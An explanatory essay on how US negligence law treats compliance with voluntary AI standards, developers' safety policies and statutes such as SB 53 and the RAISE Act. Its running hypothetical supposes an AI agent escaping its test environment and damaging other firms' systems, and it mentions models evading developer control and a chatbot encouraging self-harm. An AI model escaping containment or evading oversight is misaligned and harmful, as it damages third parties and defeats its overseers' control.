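# Voluntary AI Standards and Regulatory Compliance as Evidence of Reasonable Care

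## How negligence law uses customs and statutes

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people who act carelessly must pay for the harm they cause. In the United States it is mainly state common law, which judges develop case by case, and its details vary by state. Courts can apply it to a new technology without waiting for a legislature. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls advance regulation of the most general AI models "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing them until that changes.

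A developer sued for negligence after its AI system injures someone may respond that it followed a recognized standard, its own published safety policy, or the law. How much this defense helps depends on doctrines that courts developed in cases about ships, wagons and electrical wiring.

The plaintiff must prove four elements, each as more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies these elements to AI companies. Plaintiffs rarely have trouble establishing duty, because modern courts read it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. To establish causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is not too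 remote or unforeseeable. Bodily injury and property damage qualify as compensable harm, but courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone.

Compliance with a standard or a statute is relevant to breach, which means conduct below the standard of care. The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires, normally that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. The test is objective. Choi writes that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert who build the same kind of model are held to the same standard, and that neither could plead ignorance of a common technique. A jury usually decides after the event what reasonable care required, based on the facts of that one case.

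### When breaking a statute settles the question

Legislatures sometimes decide by statute what care requires. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the common law in its Restatements. According to section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to protect against the type of accident that the violation caused, and if the victim belongs to the class of people the legislature meant to protect. Lawyers call this negligence per se.

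*What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) explains that the rule covers local ordinances and state and federal agency regulations as well as statutes. Section 15 lists five excuses for a violation: the violator was a child or had a physical disability or incapacity; tried with reasonable care to comply; neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply; misread a requirement that the authorities had presented confusingly; or would have created more danger by complying. A violation is not excused because the violator did not know the law or because the industry customarily ignores it.

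The type of accident matters because the legislature has judged only the danger it meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a defendant had broken a law requiring separate pens for animals carried at sea, and a storm swept the animals overboard. The pens might well have kept them on deck, but the law was meant to prevent disease, so the violation did not establish negligence. The condition about the class of victims usually adds little to the question of accident type.

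The usual illustration is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a decision of New York's highest court, though there the victim was the one who broke the statute. William Martin and his wife were driving a buggy at night without the lights that the state's Highway Law required when Samuel Herzog's car struck them, killing Martin. His widow sued, and Herzog argued that Martin's own negligence had contributed to the accident, a defense that would then have defeated her claim if proved. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of negligence but did not have to, and they found for the widow.

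The high court sided with Herzog. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself" and that jurors have no power to relax a duty imposed by statute. The case met all the conditions that section 14 later set out. The lights were meant to protect other travelers, including Herzog, a collision in the dark was the kind of accident they were meant to prevent, and nobody offered an excuse. Cardozo treated causation as a separate question. The missing lights might have changed nothing if moonlight or a street lamp had made the buggy visible anyway, but the side that had broken the law had to show this.

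A jury in such a case decides whether the violation happened and whether it caused the injury, but not whether the conduct was reasonable. According to Kritchevsky, a strong majority of states follow the rule, a handful treat a violation as creating only a rebuttable presumption of negligence, and about a dozen treat it as merely some evidence of negligence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats negligence as proved until the defendant brings enough evidence against it.

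A voluntary standard, meaning a published set of practices that no law requires, cannot trigger negligence per se. The Restatement's commentary briefly explains that private standards come from private bodies and that an agency's recommendations are only recommendations. In *Jorgensen v. Horton* (1973), the Iowa Supreme Court added that negligence per se exists to keep juries from overriding a legislature, a reason that does not extend to private codes. Kritchevsky finds this distinction hard to defend. If the aim were to prefer expert judgment to a jury's, a committee of engineers would deserve at least as much deference as a city council, and statutes go out of date just as standards do. However, her remedy is to treat violations of statutes as mere evidence, which would not help a developer that wants its standards to carry more weight.

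Violating a standard can be negligence per se once a law adopts the standard. In *Lutz Industries v. Dixie Home Stores* (1955), a suit over a fire that the plaintiff blamed on bad wiring, the North Carolina Supreme Court held that the National Electrical Code had the force of law and that violating it was negligence per se. The state's 1936 building code required compliance with the electrical code, and the legislature ratified the building code in 1941. The Alaska Supreme Court reached the same result for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standards for tanks. The Texas Supreme Court refused to reach that result for a Corps of Engineers safety manual, even though military procurement regulations had adopted it by reference.

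The best-known AI standards, the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, are voluntary, so ignoring them is not negligence per se unless a law makes them binding. Even a binding standard could have a weak effect. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) points out that concrete commands, such as a requirement to use lights at night, tend to fix the standard of care, while a statute that leaves people room in how they comply may only inform the court's view.

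### Custom as evidence

Custom is what others in the same line of activity usually do, and it can include a published standard if the industry actually follows it. Under section 13 of the Restatement, following a custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. Neither decides the case, and a jury may disregard the custom entirely. This rule is now universal, but a century ago some courts treated customary conduct as complete proof of care, while others refused to let the jury hear about it.

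In practice, evidence that a defendant fell short of custom carries more weight than evidence that it conformed. Clarence Morris, a torts scholar whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern rule, observed that conformity only raises questions about whether another precaution was practical, whether the defendant could have known of it, and whether a verdict against this defendant would condemn a whole trade. Proof that the defendant did less than others tends to settle these questions, since the others' conduct shows that the precaution was feasible. A defendant can still justify the departure, for instance by showing that it dealt with the risk in another way. An AI developer therefore loses more by falling short of common practice than it gains by following it.

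*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, shows how little conformity to custom may count. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, but the wind rose to a gale the next day and two barges were lost off the New Jersey coast. Radio reports had predicted strengthening winds, and masters of other tows who received them had sheltered at the breakwater. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the reports because the only radio sets on board belonged to the crew and were not working.

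The court held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable for the loss, even though only one line in the trade equipped its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must in the end say what is required.

Hand's language went further than his case required, because he also found no custom about radios at all. Some tugs had them and some did not, and he reasoned that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can easily say they were right. Frontier AI may often present the same situation, with one company taking a precaution that its rivals have not. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves weight because it reflects accumulated experience, and new AI standards have little experience behind them. According to Choi,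 though, reasonable care would not require a developer to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

Medicine and law are exceptions because courts measure doctors and lawyers by the customary practice of their profession. A doctor who followed an accepted school of practice has met the standard of care even if doctors of another school disagree. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better than the ordinary test, because practices are changing fast and experts disagree. If courts agreed, following an established practice would be a nearly complete defense to a claim of breach. But Hurwitz and Lu note that the professional standard mostly applies to self-regulating professions with their own licensing and discipline. The computer scientists who build AI systems do not belong to such a profession, so for now developers should expect courts to apply the rule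 of *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Weighing a precaution against the loss it prevents

If custom is not the measure of care, a court needs some other way to decide which precautions were due. Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned the sinking of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York's North River. The question was when a barge owner is at fault for leaving the vessel without an attendant. Hand answered with three variables: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

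*B* < *P* × *L*

In words, a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Section 3 of the Restatement, as summarized in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, lists the same three factors without the algebra and refers to foreseeable likelihood and foreseeable severity. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, as many do, the right comparison is between its cost and the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss.

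In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent leaves its test environment and damages other firms' systems, causing $1.2 billion in total losses. The developer had followed every applicable standard, but had decided against a $3 million extra layer of isolation that would have cut the chance of such an escape from 1% to 0.5%.

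The precaution would have cut the expected loss from $12 million (1% of $1.2 billion) to $6 million. A jury could find the developer negligent for declining to spend $3 million to save others an expected $6 million, despite its perfect record of compliance. The result depends on the estimates. If the precaution had cut the risk only to 0.8%, it would have reduced the expected loss by $2.4 million, less than its cost, and omitting it would not have been negligent under the formula. The standards could be evidence of what a careful developer knew at the time about the size of the risk and the available remedies.

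After proving breach, the plaintiffs would still have to prove causation and harm. The precaution would have halved the risk, so, on these figures alone, the chance that it would have prevented this escape is exactly 50%. The plaintiffs need a chance above that, so they would have to show, perhaps from the system's logs, that the agent escaped by a route that the extra layer would have closed. Firms that lost only profits while their systems were down could also fail on the element of harm. Ramakrishnan argues that where a model behaves much as a human criminal would, courts should hold that developers owe a duty of care that covers economic injury, and should let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach. These are proposals for developing the law, and under the second, the jury could still find that the developer had been careful.

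### Four possible effects of compliance

The weakest effect compliance can have is to serve as evidence of reasonable care. In the hypothetical case, the jury would weigh the developer's compliance with every standard against the $3 million it did not spend. This is the usual rule for voluntary standards and, under section 16 of the Restatement, for statutes too. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed a fairly small set of reported technology cases and found that courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive.

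A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court would treat the developer as having taken reasonable care until the injured firms brought enough evidence to the contrary. The comparison of $3 million with $6 million might be enough, though the firms would now bear the risk that it was not.

The comparison doesn't matter if the developer has an affirmative defense. The developer has to prove that it met the conditions of the defense, and if it does, the claim fails even if the firms have proved all four elements. The firms can dispute whether the developer complied, but not whether compliance was enough. Normally only a legislature can create protection this strong. Hurwitz and Lu expect that many AI companies want standards partly as a shield against civil suits, and they warn that statutory standards rarely provide that protection unless the statute expressly grants it.

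Immunity is the strongest effect because it bars the claim itself, so a court can dismiss the suit without asking how careful the developer was. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services this kind of protection by barring claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. This immunity does not depend on meeting any safety standard, and Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers AI output, which the system generates itself.

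## Voluntary standards and developers' own policies as evidence

An AI developer defending a negligence suit is most likely to cite the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Both are process standards, meaning they cover how an organization manages risk, not how safe its product must be. A developer that followed one of them can show a jury that it had a safety process, but it still has to show that the process led to reasonable precautions.

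### What the two standards ask for

NIST (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting up the policies, responsibilities and culture an organization needs to handle risk. "Map" means working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding which risks to act on and acting on them. NIST wants organizations to repeat this work throughout a system's life, but it adds that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organizations may adopt only some parts, and they choose for themselves what to measure and what result is good enough.

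This flexibility makes it hard to say what compliance means. Two developers could test the same AI agent, set very different limits on acceptable behavior, and both truthfully report that they followed the framework. Choi thinks standards this vague are unlikely to produce agreement on what care requires, and notes that NIST itself acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks.

Some passages, however, are specific enough to help a plaintiff. NIST writes that risks of death or serious injury call for the most thorough risk management, and its practical suggestions include rigorous simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. A developer that relied on the framework at trial would have to explain why it left out any of these.

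ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, procedures and records a company uses to govern its AI work. A company can seek certification under this standard, but not under the NIST framework. A certificate is easier to put before a jury than a company's own statement that it followed NIST, but Hurwitz and Lu stress that a certificate does not measure any single safety property. They expect the parties to argue about compliance using internal documents, audit trails and expert testimony, much as in a corporate governance dispute.

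In the earlier hypothetical, a developer declined to spend $3 million on an extra layer of isolation before its agent escaped. Its certified management system might have produced a record that someone assessed the risk of escape and accepted it. The record would help to show that the developer had not ignored the risk. It would also prove that the developer knew about the risk, and the jury could still find the decision unreasonable.

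### How a standard enters a trial

Jurors can consider a standard only if the judge admits it as evidence. Federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and jurors may mistake an official-looking standard for the law. Hurwitz and Lu were surprised by how often courts treat standards mainly as a problem of evidence.

Their survey covers 107 decisions, which they found through keyword searches on the legal database Westlaw and checked by hand. They warn that the set is not comprehensive, and it leaves out disputes that ended without a published opinion. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the two parts of the article that analyze the cases and apply them to AI, working from case summaries and outlines, and people then revised the text.

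One of the article's footnotes combines two unrelated cases into a single citation, and the article describes the Tesla system in *Benavides v. Tesla* as Full Self-Driving, though the court's orders concern Autopilot. The article is therefore more reliable on the general pattern, that compliance is rarely conclusive, than on the details of any one case.

Much depends on what a party wants to prove with the standard, which is most often whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia allowed jurors to consider ISO standards as one factor among several, but would not instruct them that violating a standard was a breach in itself.

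A party may also use a standard to show that a precaution was feasible or that the industry knew of a danger. A standard published after the product was made can be good evidence of feasibility but poor evidence of knowledge. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a later standard to show that a safer design was possible. But in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974.

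This distinction will come up often with AI, because developers keep changing their systems after release. Plaintiffs will point to a later safety update as proof that the precaution was available all along. Developers will reply that plaintiffs are judging them with hindsight, and that using updates as evidence against them punishes them for improving their systems.

Plaintiffs can also use a standard against a defendant that advertised compliance with it. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed expert opinions that the defendant had promoted its compliance with certain standards without testing whether it complied. A developer that advertises its model as meeting NIST's framework could face the same accusation.

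The standard must also fit the defendant and the risk. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from suits against manufacturers because the rules bind employers, although other courts have admitted them. With AI products, one company often trains the model, another builds an application on it and a third deploys the application. A standard written for the third company may be a poor measure of what the first should have done. Hurwitz and Lu also imagine a companion app for young people whose maker's governance process never addressed self-harm. If a user hurt himself, proof of compliance would be weak evidence that the company had taken reasonable care.

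An expert usually has to connect the standard to the facts. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a federal court in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them. When no standard covers the product directly, some courts let an expert apply an equivalent one and explain why it fits. Experts in AI cases will probably use cybersecurity and software safety standards this way.

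### Standards in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo went to trial against Tesla on two claims, defective design and failure to warn. Neither was a negligence claim, but the court's rulings on standards followed a similar pattern.

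Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's classification of driving automation by level. At Level 2 the driver must supervise the car at all times, which supported Tesla's argument that the crash was McGee's responsibility. The plaintiffs objected that Tesla did not use the standard's terms with the public. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida shortly before the July 2025 trial, let Tesla use the standard. Experts on both sides and the federal highway safety regulator already relied on it.

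Tesla also relied on the absence of a standard when it asked the court to exclude the opinion of an expert for the plaintiffs, who considered Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on in places it was not designed for. Tesla argued that neither SAE nor ISO had recommended a standard to support this opinion. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) refused, citing Florida precedent that meeting industry standards is "merely evidence" that a product is not defective. The plaintiffs' expert had noted that General Motors and Ford restricted their systems to suitable roads and that federal crash investigators had recommended such a limit to Tesla. An expert for Tesla had conceded that the company could impose one.

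The jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that jurors accepted the plaintiffs' theories of what was wrong with the design. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the SAE classification mattered. The classification did not prevent Tesla from being held liable, but it may have helped persuade jurors that McGee was mostly at fault. Judge Bloom declined to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That July the case was before a federal appeals court, where three state attorneys general supported Tesla, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reported.

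### Whether courts already rely on the NIST framework

Carmakers and regulators commonly used the SAE classification before the trial. AI risk frameworks have less of a record in court, but *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, states that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care.

The article does not support this. Its discussion of litigation says only that courts can use such frameworks, and the decisions it cites on the standard of care come from a 2000 suit against a South Carolina school district and a 2012 suit against a cruise line. The one AI case in its notes, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is an example of plaintiffs suing over chatbots as defective products. Hurwitz and Lu also cite no ruling that applies the NIST framework to an AI developer. Elizabeth Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells,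 writes in *Negligence & AI* (2026) that courts are likely to consult voluntary frameworks along with industry practice and expert testimony, and Fryc's claim is best read as a prediction too.

Railroad trade associations developed standards for couplers and brakes after accidents had occurred, and Congress later wrote some of those standards into law. By the time courts gave them weight, they reflected years of experience with what went wrong. AI standards do not yet reflect such experience, so Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will soon treat them as the measure of care. However, they also think jurors who cannot assess the technology might be tempted to accept a recognized framework as a sign that the developer did enough.

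### Strict product liability

A plaintiff may avoid the question of care by suing in strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Courts disagree about whether evidence of compliance with standards is admissible in such cases. Hurwitz and Lu report that in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that a design is not defective. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

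The California Supreme Court took a middle position in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), allowing manufacturers to offer evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost, but not to argue that they were careful and so should not be liable. Many other courts admit compliance evidence more freely and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. Fryc goes too far in writing that following NIST or ISO standards can settle most strict liability cases over AI.

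The Pennsylvania court's objection applies especially to process standards, since a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 describes only the developer's conduct. In California a developer might still use its risk assessments to show what a safer design would have cost. How often this will matter depends on whether courts treat AI systems as products, which is uncertain because developers run many of them as online services and update them continuously. *Garcia*, a suit over a teenager's death, might have answered this. The trial court let key claims proceed in May 2025, but reports of a settlement followed in January 2026. Choi adds that courts now decide most product liability questions by asking what was reasonable, so the two kinds of claim often differ less than their names suggest.

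### Punitive damages

Compliance may help a defendant more when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. The plaintiff usually has to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger, and that is harder to prove against a company that made a real effort to meet a recognized standard. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court in Georgia rejected a claim for punitive damages before trial because the forklift met the applicable standards.

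The protection has limits. Fryc lists cases in which courts did not treat compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith. In one, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In another, the company had known of a remaining risk but had not warned people or fixed it. The hypothetical developer's refusal to spend $3 million could look like the first case, depending on what its managers wrote at the time.

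Punitive damages can far exceed compensation. In *Benavides*, $200 million of the roughly $243 million award against Tesla was punitive. The attorneys general argue that the trial court should have applied a Florida rule limiting punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, so the rule would reduce the punitive damages to roughly $129 million.

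### Developers' own safety policies

Many developers also publish safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describing how they test for and limit dangerous behavior or misuse of their models. In other industries, courts treat a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive evidence. Because outside standards for AI are limited, Hurwitz and Lu expect a developer's own documented process to be the most concrete standard that many courts will see.

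A policy helps the defense if the developer wrote it before the accident, aimed it at the kind of risk that materialized, and can prove that employees followed it. Suppose the hypothetical developer's policy required an outside review of its isolation measures before each test of a new agent. If the reviewers approved the existing measures, the developer has a good answer to the charge that it ignored the danger, though the jury could still decide that it should have paid for the extra layer of isolation.

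If the developer skipped the review to save time, the policy becomes evidence for the plaintiffs. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts decision, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), for the rule that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when the departure increases risk. The developer could hardly argue that the review was impractical or that nobody had thought of it. It could legitimately argue that its policy went beyond reasonable care, which is all the law requires. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a review would have prevented the escape.

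References to outside standards in a policy have a similar effect. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), a company's documents mentioned certain safety standards, which supported an inference that the company considered them relevant. A developer that cites NIST throughout its policy will struggle to persuade a court that the framework is irrelevant to its work.

Plaintiffs sometimes go further and argue that a published promise created a legal duty. This argument seldom succeeds. Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, they typically have to show that someone relied on the promise or that the defendant's undertaking increased the risk. In the *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017), where the plaintiffs sought compensation for purely economic losses, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company had taken on a duty by undertaking to comply with an industry policy.

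Since developers usually owe a general duty of care, the argument matters mainly where that duty does not apply. Examples are lost profits without physical damage and harm by third parties, which the law does not normally oblige anyone to prevent. Firms that lost only profits when the hypothetical agent disrupted their systems might therefore make this argument. Their case would be stronger if they had dropped their own protections because the developer promised to contain its agents. Firms that had never read the policy could not claim to have relied on it.

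This gives lawyers a reason to prefer modest policies. Och warns that plaintiffs can recast statements about best practices as a self-imposed duty. She advises companies to keep their policies realistic and matched to the risk, and to be able to show that they follow them. A company following that advice might reasonably delete a promise it was unsure of keeping, even if trying to keep it would have made its models safer.

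The pressure probably discourages vague or aspirational language more than safety work itself. Having no policy is also dangerous, because a plaintiff can argue that the developer had no defensible process, and some laws now require developers to publish a policy. Och does not offer evidence that companies have weakened their policies for fear of lawsuits. Her advice encourages specific commitments, with records to prove that the company kept them, and these are also more useful to outsiders than broad promises.

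### When similar policies become a custom

If the leading developers all promise the same precaution, a court might regard it as the custom of the industry. Choi sees some reason to expect agreement, since commercial developers use similar techniques and form a fairly small community. But custom consists of what companies do, so a party relying on it would need testimony or records showing that the companies actually take the precaution they have promised.

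No fixed number of companies is enough to establish an industry custom. Hurwitz and Lu ask what industry practice can mean when a handful of firms may set it. Courts have previously examined who was behind a supposed consensus. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted doubts about whether the committee that wrote a standard represented a broad cross-section of those affected. Smaller developers could raise the same objection to a custom set by three or four of the richest laboratories, especially if the precaution requires computing power or staff they cannot afford.

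The uncertainty matters less to plaintiffs, who can win without an established custom, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. In *Benavides*, the court let the jury hear the expert's opinion because several other manufacturers had thought the limit necessary, even if the industry had not universally accepted it.

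## Whether obeying the law protects a developer from liability

Obeying a safety statute rarely rules out negligence, although breaking one can establish it. Under Section 16 of the Restatement, complying with a relevant statute is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find it negligent for omitting precautions that the statute did not require. Section 16 also provides that a defendant is never negligent for omitting a precaution that would have forced it to break a statute. For example, if a privacy law barred a developer from storing users' conversations, a plaintiff could not argue that a careful developer would have stored them and searched them for signs of misuse.

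State courts widely follow the first rule. Under NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, a standard New Mexico jury instruction, compliance with government rules is "evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". In *Blasing v. P.R.L. Hardenbergh Co.* (1975), a Minnesota case on vLex about a fire started by paint remover vapors, the court upheld a finding that the warnings were negligent and held that obeying a statute does not rule out such a finding.

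The law treats violation and compliance differently because safety statutes usually set a minimum. Someone who falls below it has omitted something the legislature required of everyone, while someone who meets it may still have faced a danger the legislature never considered. If William Martin's buggy had carried lights, he could still have been negligent for steering into Herzog's path. The difference disappears in states that give violations less weight. *Is the Violation of a Statute Negligence Per Se*, an article from the Arkansas law firm Mitchell Williams, explains that in Arkansas a violation is only evidence of negligence, and compliance does not settle the question either.

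The American Law Institute's separate Restatement on products liability takes a similar approach. Under section 4, a product whose design or warnings violate a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance is relevant but does not prevent a court from finding a defect. According to the commentary, a court may occasionally treat compliance as conclusive, for instance when the rule is recent, addresses the exact issue in the case, and resulted from a thorough, expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if companies misled the agency or withheld information from it.

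### Presumptions and preemption

Some state legislatures have given compliance more weight. A Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard did not adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

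In *Toyota Motor Sales v. Reavis* (2021), two children in the back of a Lexus suffered serious head injuries when another car hit it from behind and the front seats collapsed onto them. The seats met the federal standard, which under Texas law creates a rebuttable presumption that the manufacturer is not liable, but a Dallas appeals court held that jurors had enough evidence to find the standard inadequate. A frontier AI developer could not use this presumption today, because no mandatory federal safety standard covers its models.

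Michigan went further for prescription drugs. Its statute protected a drug's maker from liability if federal regulators had approved the drug and its label, with narrow exceptions for bribery and fraud on the regulator. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the statute against the argument that it unlawfully gave legislative power to a federal agency. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

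Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can end a claim even if the defendant was careless. Congress sometimes preempts state law expressly, as in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed review. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the duties enforced in a negligence suit are also state "requirements", so the statute barred the claims. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer violated the federal requirements.

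A claim can also fail because it conflicts with a federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint and introduce them gradually, and a state-law duty to install airbags at once would have defeated that plan. The Court held that federal law preempted the claim, even though the statute preserved common-law liability in general terms.

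FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from liability in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of the company's anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court let her claim stand because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and because Congress had not meant drug regulation to displace such suits.

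In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) proposes that courts ask whether a statute rests on a policy decision that bears on the tort claim. He applies this test to negligence per se, the compliance defense and preemption. It is a better test than regulatory approval, which makes these outcomes look inconsistent. In *Geier*, the regulators had decided against requiring airbags immediately, while in *Wyeth* nobody had decided that a stronger warning would be a mistake.

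Congress could preempt claims against AI developers too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care. Whether such a law would also bar negligence suits would depend on its wording. After *Riegel*, a ban on state "requirements" could cover tort duties unless Congress clearly preserved them.

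### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) notes. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, but the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The two laws share much of their wording. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a safety policy describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)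 Act* uses the same verbs, so both states legally require these companies to follow their published policies.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

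Developers must also publish a report when they release a model, and large developers must summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Shorter deadlines apply when lives are in immediate danger.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Employees can bring their own suits if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It expressly creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the act itself.

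Plaintiffs can still bring ordinary negligence suits in both states. Each statute provides that its duties add to those under other law, and that it does not limit existing rights or remedies. Compliance with either law is only evidence of reasonable care, as under section 16.

### How much care the disclosure laws demand

Compliance will often be weak evidence of reasonable care. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk or a minimum set of safeguards. A developer must describe how it applies mitigations, but it chooses the mitigations itself. Both legislatures also found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so they evidently did not think that publishing a policy was all the care a developer owed.

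If the developer in the earlier hypothetical was large enough, SB 53 would have required it to describe how it managed risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model might get around oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. The developer could have done both without deciding whether the extra layer of isolation was worth $3 million, which is the question the jury would face.

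Compliance would be better evidence of reasonable care if the policy was demanding and outsiders had checked that the developer followed it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that too much emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork without becoming safer. A jury cannot tell from compliance alone whether a developer became safer or only generated paperwork, so the developer would need witnesses to explain what its process changed.

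A developer with no policy would be in a worse position. Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made such policies an industry best practice. A plaintiff suing a company too small for the duty to apply could cite that finding as evidence of custom. The company could answer that the legislature had chosen to exempt it.

### When a developer breaks its own policy

Before these laws, departing from a safety policy was at most evidence of negligence. Now that a large developer must comply with its policy, a plaintiff can argue that violating the policy also violates the statute and is therefore negligence per se. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

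The accident would sometimes be the type the statutes are meant to prevent. If the hypothetical developer skipped an outside review of its isolation measures that its policy required, and an agent then escaped and did $1.2 billion in damage, that accident would be close to what the legislature had in mind. A chatbot encouraging one user to hurt himself would not be, because the statutes are aimed at much larger disasters.

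New York's act denies a private right of action, but a victim could still argue that violating the act is negligence. The claim would rest on the common law and use the statute only to define reasonable care, and the act preserves existing remedies. However, a court might think that treating every violation as negligence would allow the private suits that the legislature refused to create.

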